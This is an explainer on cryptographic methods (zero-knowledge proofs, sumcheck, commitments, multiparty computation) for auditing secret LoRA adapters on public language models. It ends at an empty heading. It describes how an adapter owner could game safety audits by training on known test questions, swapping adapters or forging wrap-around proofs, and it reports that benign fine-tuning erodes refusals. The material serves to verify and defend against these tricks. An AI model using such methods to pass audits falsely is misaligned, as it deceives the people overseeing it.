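# Zero-knowledge proofs and secure computation for verifying private model adapters

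## Private adapters and the cryptographic tools for checking them

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a published language model behaves. Its owner can keep it secret even when anyone can download the base model it runs on. An auditor testing the adapted model for safety can query the owner's server, but without the adapter's weights cannot tell which weights produced the answers. Several cryptographic methods address parts of this problem. For example, a zero-knowledge proof lets the owner prove a fact about the adapter to the auditor without revealing the adapter.

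### LoRA adapters

Most adapters in this literature use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed as a cheap substitute for retraining a whole model. A language model consists largely of weight matrices. Each matrix W takes in a vector x and returns Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every entry of W. LoRA freezes W and adds a second path beside it:

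h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. A maps x to r numbers, and B maps those to d numbers. Training changes only A and B. Since B is initially zero, the adapted model starts out identical to the base model.

A square matrix W of width 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, B and A have 4,096 × 16 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is 1/128 as many as W. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of attention matrix at rank 4, cutting the file needed for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

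Although the adapter is small, it can change every entry of W, because the product BA is a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. An owner can also add BA to W and run the result with no extra computation. A proof about only B and A involves 131,072 secret numbers per matrix, but a proof about how the adapted model answers a question has to follow the computation through the whole network, including W.

### Reasons for secrecy and reasons for checking

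Some of the reasons for keeping adapters secret are commercial. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for training adapters on somebody else's data, treats the adapter as a business asset that contains its provider's know-how. *ZKLoRA* (Roy, Potash and Villagra, 2025) considers a contributor who wants to be sure of payment before handing over the weights.

An adapter can also leak information about its training data. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He et al., 2025) tests whether an attacker with the adapter and the public base model can tell if a particular record was in the private training set. Against a Llama-2 adapter trained on medical questions, the attack reached an AUC of 0.775, meaning it ranks a record from the training set above one from outside it about 77 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. The base model helps because the attacker can compare how probable a text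 was before and after adaptation. This comparison is nearly always available, since a LoRA adapter is useless without its base model. The attack reveals much less than extracting records from the weights would, but the fact that a patient is in a certain clinic's data may itself be sensitive.

Adapters fitted to one person raise the same worry more sharply. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compares its proposed method, which shares nearly everything across users and fits only eight numbers to each, with training a separate adapter of 4.19 million parameters on each user's history. Much of each separate adapter is not personal. On four tasks, 32 directions learned from other users accounted for 54% to 68% of the squared size of a new user's weight changes, compared with under 1% for random directions. If the shared approach spreads, the secret part of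 a personal model may become very small, although eight numbers derived from someone's history are still about that person.

However, developers, customers and regulators may want to know that the adapted model is still safe. Adaptation can weaken refusals even when no one intends it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that aligned models that had complied with almost no harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% after training on 100 harmless examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on maths problems also weakened refusals substantially.

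### Who may cheat and who may pry

The owner holds the adapter and wants the auditor to accept a claim about it. The auditor wants to be sure the claim is true and may also want to see the adapter. In *zkLLMPoT*, a proof system for auditing models whose weights are all hidden, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) assume that the owner may do anything, including swapping in different weights for the test, changing the declared architecture, retuning the model after seeing the questions, or reporting a false score. They assume that the auditor is "semi-honest", meaning that it follows the procedure and reports the result truthfully but studies everything it receives to try to reconstruct the weights. Their assumptions don't cover an auditor that breaks the procedure or lies about the result.

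Because a private adapter's base model is public, the auditor can independently confirm that a proof uses the right base weights W, and the owner has far less to hide. But an auditor trying to reconstruct the private model also has much less to recover, since only the adapter is missing.

If the owner knows the test questions in advance, it can train the adapter to pass those questions and nothing else. Liang and colleagues handle this by having the owner fix the weights before the auditor chooses the questions and sends them. Each set of questions works only once, because the owner can train the next adapter on it. An auditor who has few good questions, or whose questions are too dangerous to share, may prefer never to reveal them, which requires a different cryptographic tool.

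### The tools

A commitment fixes hidden data so that its holder cannot change it later. For example, an adapter's owner can append a long random string to the adapter file and publish a hash of the result. The hash is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the adapter, and nobody knows how to find a second file that matches it. In zkLLMPoT, the owner computes the commitment to the weights once and reuses it in every later audit.

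A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, motivated the idea with a graph, which is like a map of towns and roads. The obvious way to prove that some round trip visits every town exactly once is to trace it, but that also reveals the route. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the more practical example of proving that a public number N is a valid RSA key, the product of two suitable primes, without disclosing the primes. Cryptographers call the secret information behind such a proof the witness, which is the pair of primes in the RSA example and the adapter itself in a proof about a private adapter.

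Such a proof needs three properties, which Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, define roughly as follows.

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest owner convinces the auditor with very high probability.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the auditor rejects it with very high probability, whatever the owner does.
- Zero knowledge: anything the auditor could efficiently compute after the exchange, it could also have computed after merely being told that the claim is true.

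To show that a proof is zero-knowledge, cryptographers construct a simulator, a program that does not know the secret but produces fake records of the exchange that no efficient test can tell from real ones. If someone without the adapter could have written the record, the record does not leak the adapter. The proof still reveals the claim itself. An owner who proves an exact score discloses that score, and an auditor who collects many exact scores on questions of its own choosing learns something about the adapter each time.

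Goldreich and colleagues also proved, in a paper first presented in 1986, that if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains the statements that someone with the right witness can check quickly. "The committed adapter passes at least 490 of these 500 questions" is one of them, since anybody with the adapter can check it by running the model. So researchers have known for decades that such proofs are possible, but it remained unclear whether they were practical for a network with billions of weights. Standards are also still in development. NIST's current call for threshold cryptography, which invites submissions of zero-knowledge proofs, was still receiving previews in 2026.

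Secure multiparty computation lets parties who distrust each other compute a function of their private inputs. As NIST's *PEC tools* page defines it, each party learns only what follows from its own input and output. For example, an auditor puts in secret questions, an owner puts in a secret adapter, and both learn only the score. A common method is secret sharing. To share the number 7, the owner draws a random number s, keeps it, and sends the auditor 7 − s, with all arithmetic modulo 2⁶⁴. Each share alone looks random, but the two add up to 7. The parties can add two shared numbers by each adding its own shares locally, but to multiply them they must exchange messages. VeilTune uses secret sharing, and it benefits from having a private adapter on a public base model, because both parties know the public weights W and can multiply by them without exchanging messages.

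Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data while it stays encrypted. In *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, Gentry compares it to a locked glovebox in which a worker can assemble jewellery but can't take the gold out. He also describes a toy scheme small enough to try by hand. The key is a secret odd number, such as 101. A bit is encrypted by choosing a small number, odd for 1 and even for 0, and adding a random multiple of the key. A 1 might become 5 + 37 × 101 = 3,742, and a 0 might become 4 + 20 × 101 = 2,024. Someone without the key can add these to get 5,766. The key holder divides by 101 and gets remainder 9, which is odd, so the result is 1, the correct sum modulo 2. Multiplying the two encrypted bits instead leaves remainder 5 × 4 = 20, which is even and correctly gives 0. But the small numbers, called noise, grow with each step. Multiplying by the encrypted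 1 once more brings the remainder to 100. The key holder measures distance to the nearest multiple of 101, so this decrypts as −1, which is odd and gives 1 instead of 0. Controlling this noise is a large part of why the real schemes are slow.

*Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (Bontekoe, Karastoyanova and Turkmen, 2023) mainly distinguishes multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption, which keep data confidential, from zero-knowledge proofs, which make a computation verifiable.

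| Tool | What stays secret | From whom | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The adapter | The auditor and the public | The adapter may be unsafe; a commitment only fixes it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The adapter and the model's internal values | The auditor and anyone else who checks the proof | The owner sees the test questions |
| Secure multiparty computation | The adapter and the questions | Each from the other party | The owner may put in a different adapter from the one in use |
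| Homomorphic encryption | Whatever the key holder encrypts | The party that does the computing | That party may compute something else |

Serious designs combine tools to cover the gaps listed in the right-hand column. For example, multiparty computation can keep the auditor's questions secret, but an owner could submit a harmless adapter for testing and deploy another. Preventing this requires a cryptographic commitment to the deployed adapter and a check, inside the computation, that the tested adapter matches it.

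### Three claims an owner might prove

An owner might prove that the adapted model reaches some score on a safety test. Liang and colleagues write this claim as v = L(f(S)), where S is the set of test sequences, f is the model with its committed weights, L is a public scoring rule, and v must fall in a range that the auditor set beforehand. For safety, they suggest an L that measures the probability the model gives to a fixed text, such as a refusal, which takes one pass through the network per sequence. Guo and colleagues measured safety in the more usual way, by letting the model write an answer and having a second language model judge it. To prove that kind of score, the owner would have to prove that the model generated each token of the answer, and then either prove the judge's computation too or show the answers to someone.

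An owner might instead claim that the adapted weights lie within a set distance of the base model's. The claim is usually a norm bound such as ‖BA‖ ≤ τ, where the norm might be the square root of the sum of all squared entries of BA. The bound has to apply to the product BA because an owner can double B and halve A without changing the model, so the separate sizes of B and A mean little. It also has to cover the constant by which LoRA implementations multiply BA, or an owner could prove that the product is small and then scale it up. Checking the bound doesn't require running the model, so it appears to need little computation, but it also doesn't test what the model does.

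The owner might instead prove that the adapter was produced by running a declared algorithm on a committed dataset, starting from a specified base model. Such a proof could help show that certain data stayed out of training. Liang and colleagues avoid this approach because it requires proving every training step, which they regard as impractical for large language models with current techniques. The proof also does not establish that the adapter is safe. The 100 training examples that broke refusals in the experiments of Guo and colleagues were harmless, so an owner could prove that an adapter was trained only on harmless data and still hold one that answers harmful requests.

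### Kinds of evidence

The evidence for these claims is of several kinds, which are easy to confuse. zkLLMPoT contains four of them: a theorem, a protocol, a prototype and benchmarks. The theorem bounds the chance that the auditor accepts a false score. For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, zkLLMPoT reports a security level of about 127 bits, far beyond any attacker's reach. Like most such theorems, this one rests on an assumption, here that a certain problem about discrete logarithms is hard. The protocol fixes the order of messages, from which one can work out whether the owner ever gets a chance to change the adapter after seeing the questions. The prototype shows that the pieces can be built. The benchmarks give the proving time, checking time and proof size, and from them one can estimate proving overhead, the factor by which proving a computation takes longer than running it.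 Liang and colleagues ran the benchmarks on made-up integers in the shapes of public models and added up the times for separate operations. This is a reasonable way to estimate the computing resources needed, but it did not test the safety of any actual model.

A private fine-tuning protocol can have a sound security proof and still reveal enough to copy the secret adapter. Xie and colleagues studied three earlier protocols whose proofs were sound but allowed the data owner to see some intermediate results. Using the hidden states for a single batch of 32 examples, they fitted a copy that agreed with the adapter on 99.2% of test inputs in one task. When they had only the model's output scores and slipped in some extra sentences as queries, the copy still agreed on about 94%.

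Only experiments on the behaviour of adapted models can show whether a passed test or a small distance means that a model is safe to use. Liang and colleagues state that their certificate is evidence about one specified property on the sequences the auditor chose, and should not be taken as a broader guarantee of safety.

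## The theory of proving a model's output without showing its weights

To prove a safety score, an adapter's owner must be able to prove a forward pass, which is one run of the network from a sequence of tokens to the probabilities of the next token. Most research on such proofs aims to prevent anyone from secretly substituting another model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a provider that commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is likewise meant to stop providers from saving money by using a smaller model. An adapter's owner can use the same methods to show that a committed adapter produced the outputs in a test.

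The auditor lacks the adapter and can't repeat the computation, so the owner turns every table of numbers in the computation into a polynomial. Changing one entry of a table changes the polynomial at almost every point, so the auditor can detect an error anywhere in the table by checking one random point. Liang and colleagues develop this method for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and the steps below mostly follow their construction.

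### From decimals to a finite field

Neural networks use floating-point numbers, whose rounding rules are awkward to write as equations. Proof systems instead use a finite field, which consists of the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with every sum or product reduced to its remainder modulo p. To encode a weight, Liang and colleagues multiply it by a public scale, round down and take the remainder. With a toy prime of 97 and a scale of 10, 1.2 becomes 12, and −0.3 becomes −3, which is the same as 94 modulo 97. Their product is 12 × 94 = 1,128, which leaves remainder 61. Since 61 = 97 − 36, this represents −36, or −0.36 at the new scale of 100.

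To get back to a scale of 10, the owner has to divide −36 by 10 and round to −4. Rounding is hard to express with additions and multiplications alone, so the owner supplies the rounded value c and proves that −36 + 5 − 10c lies between 0 and 9. For c = −4, this expression equals 9. Qu and colleagues call such a supplied value "advice" and also use it for division and square roots. Earlier systems simulated each of those operations with hundreds or thousands of equations, whereas a supplied answer needs one range check.

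These steps define an integer model, and the proof is about that model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) argues that providers run a different model, and that the two can give different tokens on long sequences or when two tokens are nearly tied. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) avoids the mismatch by having the server run the integer model itself, with some loss of accuracy.

### Tables as polynomials

A matrix with 2ⁿ entries is a table in which each entry T(b) has an n-bit address b. Its multilinear extension is the polynomial

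T(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_b T(b) · Π_k [b_k x_k + (1 − b_k)(1 − x_k)]

where the sum runs over all addresses and the product over the n bits. At any address, every term but one is zero, so the polynomial returns the table's entry. It also has a value at points that are not addresses, such as x₁ = 10. For example, the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) has the extension 5 + 2s + t, where s is the row bit and t the column bit.

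"Multilinear" means that no variable is squared, and only one such polynomial fits a given table. If two tables differ, their extensions agree at a random point with probability at most n/p, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. A square matrix of width 4,096 has 2²⁴ entries, so n = 24. With the 255-bit prime that Liang and colleagues use, the chance of missing a difference is at most about 24/2²⁵⁵.

### Committing to the hidden tables

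Every later check reduces to checking the value of a hidden table's polynomial at a random point. A polynomial commitment lets the owner fix the table and then prove that value without showing the table. The owner must fix the table before learning the point, because otherwise they could choose a table that passes the check at that point.

Liang and colleagues use Pedersen commitments. These work in a group where anyone can quickly compute k·g, meaning g added to itself k times, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover k from the result. Recovering k is the discrete logarithm problem. The setup fixes random public group elements g₁, …, g_m and h. The owner arranges its table as a grid and commits to each row (t₁, …, t_m) as

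C = t₁g₁ + … + t_m g_m + ρh

where ρ is a fresh random number. An owner who could open C to a different row could also find a relation among the public elements, which would mean solving the discrete logarithm problem. The term ρh makes C uniformly random whatever the row contains. Without it, an auditor who suspected a particular row could compute its commitment and compare.

These commitments can be added together. The value of an extension at a point is a weighted sum of the table's entries, with weights that anyone can compute, so the auditor can combine the row commitments into a commitment to one combined row. The owner then proves one inner product involving that row. An adapter matrix of rank 16 and width 4,096 has 65,536 entries, so 256 row commitments cover it.

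Other systems use hash functions. Solberg lengthens each table with an error-correcting code so that any two different tables differ in about half or more of the resulting positions. The prover hashes the result into a tree and later opens 153 random positions for checking. This avoids the slow arithmetic of large groups and works with small primes.

### Proving a matrix product

Let X be a matrix with one column for each token, and let Y = WX. The extensions then satisfy

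Y(s, t) = Σ_b W(s, b) X(b, t)

for any s and t in the field, where b still runs only over real addresses. The auditor picks s and t at random and needs to check only this one sum, which has 4,096 terms for a matrix of that width. Even so, the auditor can't add up the terms, because some of the numbers are secret.

The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, proves such a sum one address bit at a time. Suppose the owner claims that the sum of g(b) over all n-bit addresses b equals c.

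1. The owner leaves the first bit as a variable z, adds up the terms over all the other bits, and sends the resulting polynomial g₁(z).
2. The auditor checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = c, because the first bit is either 0 or 1.
3. The auditor picks a random field element v₁. The owner now has to prove that the remaining sum, with the first bit replaced by v₁, equals g₁(v₁).
4. They repeat this for each remaining bit. At the end, the only claim left is the value of g at one random point.

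For a matrix product, g is W(s, b) times X(b, t), so each polynomial is quadratic and three numbers specify it. A width of 4,096 needs 12 rounds, or 36 numbers in total. Multiplying the matrix by 512 tokens takes about 8.6 billion multiplications, but the owner's extra work grows only with the number of entries in the two matrices, about 19 million.

Here is a product small enough to check by hand, again modulo 97:

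| Matrix | Rows | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| W | (5, 6), (7, 8) | W(s, b) = 5 + 2s + b |
| X | (1, 2), (3, 4) | X(b, t) = 1 + 2b + t |
| Y = WX | (23, 34), (31, 46) | Y(s, t) = 23 + 8s + 11t + 4st |

The auditor picks s = 10 and t = 7, where Y is 460, or 72 modulo 97. The inner width is 2, so b is a single bit and one round is enough. The owner sends

g(z) = (25 + z)(8 + 2z) = 6 + 58z + 2z² modulo 97

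and the auditor finds that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 66 = 72, as claimed. It then picks v = 4, where g is 76. Finally, it obtains W(10, 4) = 29 and X(4, 7) = 16 from the commitments. Their product is 464, which is also 76 modulo 97, so it accepts.

Now suppose the owner changes the last entry of Y from 46 to 47. This adds st to the extension of Y, so the claimed value at (10, 7) becomes 45. The change would go unnoticed only if s or t were 0, which happens for 193 of the 9,409 possible pairs, or about 2%. Otherwise the owner has to defend a false sum. The honest g adds up to 72, so the owner must send a different quadratic, which can agree with g at no more than two points. The owner can choose these points. For example, adding 33(z − 2)(z − 3) to g gives a sum of 45 and a false polynomial that matches g at 2 and 3. But the auditor picks 2 or 3 with probability only 2/97. At v = 4 the false polynomial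 gives 45, whereas the committed tables give 76, so the auditor rejects.

In total, a cheating owner goes undetected with probability at most 4/97, or about 4%. With a 255-bit prime, the bound is 4/2²⁵⁵. In general, a sumcheck over n bits with polynomials of degree μ has an error of at most μn/p. Doubling the inner width of a matrix adds only one round, so cheating is barely easier with a large model than with a small one.

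### Softmax, normalization and activation functions

Transformers also need operations that are not sums and products. The simplest are activation functions, which change each number separately. The owner and auditor agree on a public table that lists every allowed input with its output. A lookup argument then proves that each hidden input–output pair appears in the table. The auditor first picks a random r, which turns each pair into a single number, input + r × output. If a₁, a₂, … are the hidden numbers and t₁, t₂, … are the table's, the owner proves that

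Σ_i 1/(β + a_i) = Σ_j m_j/(β + t_j)

at a random β, where m_j counts how often the owner used entry j. Say that the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the hidden values are 2, 2 and 3. Both sides are then 2/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 3). If one of the hidden values were 7, the left side would include 1/(β + 7), which nothing on the right could match, and the two sides would agree for only a few values of β. Since both sides are sums, the owner can prove them with sumcheck. The auditor builds the table itself, because an owner who chose the table could choose a different activation function. A range check, like the one for rounding, is a lookup in a table of consecutive integers.

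Softmax turns a row of attention scores into weights that add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The owner first subtracts each score from the largest in its row. Solberg's table of exponentials has 2²³ entries and none for negative differences, so if the owner claims too small a maximum, any score above it fails its lookup. Liang and colleagues use smaller tables by splitting each number into groups of digits. For example, 12,345 is 12,000 + 345, and the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so two tables of 1,000 entries can replace one of a million.

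Normalization rescales each token's vector to a standard size. The owner proves the sum of squares with sumcheck, looks up its inverse square root once per token, and proves the final multiplication with another sumcheck.

### Why the arithmetic must not wrap around

Equations in a finite field hold only modulo p, and an owner can exploit this. In the rounding example, suppose the owner claims c = 26 instead of the correct value, −4. Then −36 + 5 − 260 = −291, which is −3 × 97. Its remainder modulo 97 is 0, which lies between 0 and 9, so the range check passes and the owner has turned −0.4 into 2.6.

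A second range check, which requires c to lie between −4 and 4, prevents this. If the number to be rounded is between −40 and 40, the checked expression then stays between −75 and 85, where no value can wrap around into 0 to 9 modulo 97. In general, every equation needs bounds on its terms that keep both sides below p, so that it holds modulo p only if it also holds for ordinary integers.

A 255-bit prime leaves plenty of room. Solberg uses a 31-bit prime, about 2³¹, and a single sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers already reaches 2²⁹, so he proves a bound for every equation in his system. He also tested the bounds with forgeries, including one that changed every token a small test model generated. The verifier rejected it, but would have accepted it if one inequality had kept its original form, whose values could exceed p.

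Arithmetic is faster with small primes. A 31-bit number fits in one machine word and the product of two fits in 64 bits, whereas a 255-bit number takes four 64-bit words and multiplying two takes about 16 word multiplications before the reduction modulo p. But a random check over only 2³¹ values is too weak, because the owner could retry until a false proof passed. Solberg therefore keeps the data in the small field but draws the auditor's random numbers from an extension field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, each made of four small-field elements. A small prime also weakens lookup checks, because p copies of the same false value a contribute p/(β + a) to the equation, which is zero modulo p, so they go undetected. A Sable proof for 16,384 tokens makes about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups, more than 300 times p, so Solberg splits them into groups of at most 2³⁰.

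### Chaining the layers

The owner proves the layers in reverse order, starting from the claimed result. Sumcheck turns a claim about the last layer's output into one claim about that layer's weights and another about its input. The owner settles the weight claim by opening a commitment. The input is the previous layer's output, so the owner repeats the process until the remaining claim is about the original tokens, which the auditor knows. Transformers also add each block's input back to its output, which needs no sumcheck because the extension of a sum is the sum of the extensions.

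The auditor has to check that the claim left over from one layer is exactly the claim the next step proves. Otherwise the owner could supply valid proofs of unrelated computations. Skipping layers is also unsafe. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and suggests which to check first when an auditor can't check them all, but notes that full soundness requires checking every layer.

### Where the adapter enters

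At an adapted matrix, the layer computes H = WX + B(AX). Suppose that the auditor holds a claim about H(s, t). The owner divides the value into a part from W and a part from the adapter, and the auditor checks that they add up. With Z = AX, the owner then proves three products:

- (WX)(s, t) = Σ_b W(s, b) X(b, t), which takes 12 rounds at width 4,096
- (BZ)(s, t) = Σ_j B(s, j) Z(j, t), which takes 4 rounds at rank 16
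- Z(w, t) = Σ_b A(w, b) X(b, t), which takes another 12 rounds, where w is the random point left over from the product with B.

The owner settles the claims about B and A by opening its commitments to them. W is public, so the auditor can evaluate its extension directly. Alternatively, the auditor can compute a commitment to W once from the published file and have the owner open that commitment in every proof, as Sable does for open models. The products leave two claims about X at different points, and a further sumcheck merges them into one.

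Even if the owner's server runs the merged matrix W + BA, it is better to prove the W and BA paths separately. The merged matrix is entirely secret, so the owner would have to commit to all its entries, 128 times as many as B and A have at rank 16. The main benefit of a public base model is that the owner can commit only to B and A. In zkLLMPoT, committing to the weights is the only step where the amount of work depends on the size of the model and not on the test.

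The auditor knows the base weights W but can't compute WX, because after the first adapted matrix, the input X depends on the adapter. If the owner revealed X and the output H, the auditor could subtract WX from H to get BAX, and with enough different tokens could solve for the adapter's update, BA. At width 4,096, this takes 4,096 linearly independent columns of X, which eight sequences of 512 tokens could supply. So the owner has to hide the activations and prove every operation on them, including the softmaxes and normalizations that the adapter doesn't directly change.

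The activations can also far outnumber the weights. For 16,384 tokens through a model with about 33 billion weights, Solberg's prover commits to about 6 × 10¹¹ intermediate values, 18 times the number of weights. Making the weights public spares the prover only the layers before the first adapted matrix, which the auditor can run itself on the public tokens. An owner who adapted only the last quarter of the layers would have to prove only about a quarter of the network.

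### Removing the auditor's messages

In the protocol so far, the auditor keeps sending random numbers. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces each one with a hash of everything the owner has sent up to that point. The owner can then produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later by recomputing the hashes.

In the 2 × 2 example, an owner who knew in advance that v would be 2 could send a false polynomial that matches the true one at that point. Hashing prevents this because v is determined only after the owner has fixed its polynomial. For the same reason, the hash has to cover the whole claim, including the commitments, the tokens and the public tables. Solberg's transcript begins with these and draws the random numbers for the lookups only after absorbing every commitment and every count m_j.

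Without a live auditor, the owner can also make many attempts in private, changing some message slightly each time to get new random numbers. If each attempt had a 4% chance of success, the owner would need about 25 attempts on average. Sable's soundness error is about 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, so an owner who computed 2⁶⁰ hashes would succeed with probability at most about 2⁻⁴³. Part of this margin comes from a puzzle that requires about a billion hashes for each attempt at the final spot checks.

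The transform does not replace the auditor's choice of test questions, which still has to come after the owner commits to the adapter.

### Hiding what the checks reveal

Sumcheck by itself is not zero-knowledge. In the worked example, the auditor learned that W(10, 4) = 29, which is a linear equation in the four entries of W. Four such equations at different points would normally reveal the whole matrix. The polynomial g also depends on the secret entries.

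Liang and colleagues add a random mask to each polynomial the owner sends and use the blinded commitments described above. But in their written description, the auditor still sees the value of each hidden table at the opened point, so each opening of an adapter matrix reveals one equation in its 65,536 unknown entries. The leak is slow, but it means the protocol as described is not strictly zero-knowledge. Stricter designs also randomise these values.

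Sable does not try to hide the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal every weight of a closed model, because each proof opens new positions of the same encoded tables. A private adapter would be revealed much sooner, after about 150 proofs by the same calculation if each 65,536-entry matrix were encoded as its own column. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that VEIL, a tool from Succinct, adds zero knowledge to hash-based proofs of this type with about 3% more proving time.

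### What a soundness theorem guarantees

In zkLLMPoT's soundness theorem, the bound on a cheating owner's chance of success is

ε ≤ Σ_a ε_a + ε_open + Adv_DL

where ε_a is the error of each sumcheck or lookup, ε_open is the total error of the commitment openings, and Adv_DL is the probability that the owner solves the discrete logarithm problem. To prove it, Liang and colleagues start from a false output and work backward. At each layer, either the owner was lucky with a random number or a false claim passes to the layer before. If the owner is never lucky, the false claim eventually reaches either the public tokens, where the auditor sees it, or a commitment, which the owner can't open to a false value.

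For a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, the sum covers 1,926 arguments but is less than 2⁻²⁰⁹. The other two terms are about 2⁻¹²⁸ each, which gives the 127 bits of security mentioned earlier. The cryptographic assumption is therefore the weakest part, and the random checks add almost nothing to the risk. A large quantum computer could solve discrete logarithms and forge such proofs, but it could not recover the adapter from the commitments, because they are random whatever they contain.

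Because the commitment is perfectly hiding, for any adapter there is some ρ that would have produced the same commitment. The statement "this commitment contains an adapter that scores v" is therefore true whenever such an adapter exists, even if the owner has never found one. The proof needs a stronger property called knowledge soundness, which means that if an owner can convince the auditor, an efficient procedure with access to the owner's program could extract an adapter that satisfies the claim. Song requires this property for a similar reason, since his proofs are meant to show that the provider holds a valid record of the computation.

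Solberg's theorem for Sable assumes that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash and that the hash behaves like a random function. The second assumption, called the random-oracle model, is an idealisation that is known to fail for some protocols. The theorem also assumes that the auditor gets the public tables and constants from someone other than the prover. It uses no discrete logarithms.

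Sable's no-wrap bounds hold only if every committed weight lies between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this when the weights are public, but a prover with secret weights could commit to numbers large enough to wrap around, so it would have to prove once that every weight is in range, using one lookup per weight. Solberg has not built this step. It would take little computation for an adapter on a public base model, because only B and A need it, which comes to 131,072 lookups for each matrix adapted at rank 16.

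The theorem covers only the protocol, so a programming mistake can still break the software that implements it. Solberg notes that Anthropic's developers proved soundness and zero knowledge for their system, FlashProve, in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but only tested the C++ and GPU code that produces the proofs.

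## The theory of proving that an adapter is close to its base model

An owner can prove that the adapter moves the weights no more than a set distance from the base model's, without proving a forward pass. The adapted matrix is W + BA, so subtracting the base matrix W leaves BA, and the distance depends only on B and A. The proof therefore takes very little computation. But a bound on the distance is useful only if it also limits what the model does, and for a deep network the resulting limit is extremely weak.

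### Three distances

The simplest distance is the Frobenius norm, ‖BA‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of BA. Bounding it limits the total change to the weights and the effect on a typical input. If the entries of x are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖BAx‖² is ‖BA‖_F².

The largest singular value, σ₁, is the greatest factor by which BA can lengthen any vector. Limiting it limits the layer's response to every input, including one that an attacker has designed. A matrix of rank r has at most r nonzero singular values, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, so

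σ₁ ≤ ‖BA‖_F ≤ √r · σ₁

The Frobenius norm of a rank-16 matrix is at most 4 times its largest singular value, σ₁, compared with up to 64 times for an arbitrary matrix of width 4,096. A limit on the Frobenius norm therefore also limits σ₁ reasonably tightly.

The third distance compares the two models' outputs on given prompts. One version is the largest change in any logit, the raw score that softmax turns into a token's probability. If no logit moves by more than ε, no token's probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2ε), which is about 11% for ε = 0.05. But even if this limit holds at every token, the changes can compound over a 100-token answer to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is enough to raise the answer's probability from one in a million to about 2%. This distance is the closest to what an auditor cares about, but it covers only the chosen prompts, and the owner has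 to prove a forward pass of the adapted model to establish it.

### Computing the norm without forming BA

The matrix BA has 16.8 million entries at width 4,096, but the owner never has to compute them. The squared Frobenius norm of any matrix M is the trace of MᵀM, meaning the sum of its diagonal entries, because each diagonal entry is the squared length of one column of M. For M = BA this gives

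‖BA‖_F² = trace(AᵀBᵀBA) = trace((BᵀB)(AAᵀ))

The last step uses the rule that trace(XY) = trace(YX) to move Aᵀ from the front to the back. The matrices G = BᵀB and H = AAᵀ are only r × r. They are symmetric, so the trace of GH is the sum of G_ij × H_ij over all i and j.

For example, let B be the column (1, 2) and A the row (1, 3). Then BA has rows (1, 3) and (2, 6), and its squared entries add up to 50. The short way gives G = 1 + 4 = 5 and H = 1 + 9 = 10, whose product is also 50.

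At width 4,096 and rank 16, the multiplications are as follows.

| Using G and H | Multiplications | Forming BA | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| BᵀB: 16 × 16 × 4,096 | 1,048,576 | BA: 4,096 × 4,096 × 16 | 268,435,456 |
| AAᵀ: 16 × 16 × 4,096 | 1,048,576 | Squaring each entry | 16,777,216 |
| Trace: 16 × 16 | 256 | | |
| Total | 2,097,408 | Total | 285,212,672 |

The first method needs about 136 times fewer multiplications, and three sumchecks turn it into a proof. The first sumcheck runs for 8 rounds over the 256 products G_ij × H_ij and leaves one claim about G and one about H, each at a random point. The other two run for 12 rounds each and reduce these to claims about B and A, which the owner proves by opening its commitments. A false total passes all three sumchecks with probability at most 64/p, which is negligible for a 255-bit prime p.

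G and H also give a tighter upper bound on σ₁. The trace of (GH)² is the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values, so at rank 16 its fourth root lies between σ₁ and 2σ₁. Computing it takes only about 4,000 more multiplications. Higher powers give tighter bounds, but their values eventually become too large for the field.

### Why no forward pass is needed

Computing the norm doesn't involve a prompt, so there are no activations to hide and no softmaxes or normalizations to prove. An adapter that changes 128 matrices of this size needs about 268 million multiplications, about as many as computing BA for one matrix. A model with 7 billion weights does about 7 billion multiplications per token, so the norm computation takes about 4% as many as processing one token. The owner also needs only one proof per adapter, and the auditor has no test questions to keep secret or replace.

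However, the proof covers only the committed B and A, so the auditor also needs to know that the deployed model is W + BA for the published W. An owner who secretly retrained W as well could still truthfully prove that the adapter is tiny. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which presents a design for proving the training process itself, addresses this by hashing the frozen base weights and requiring them to match public commitments.

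### Proving that the norm is below the limit

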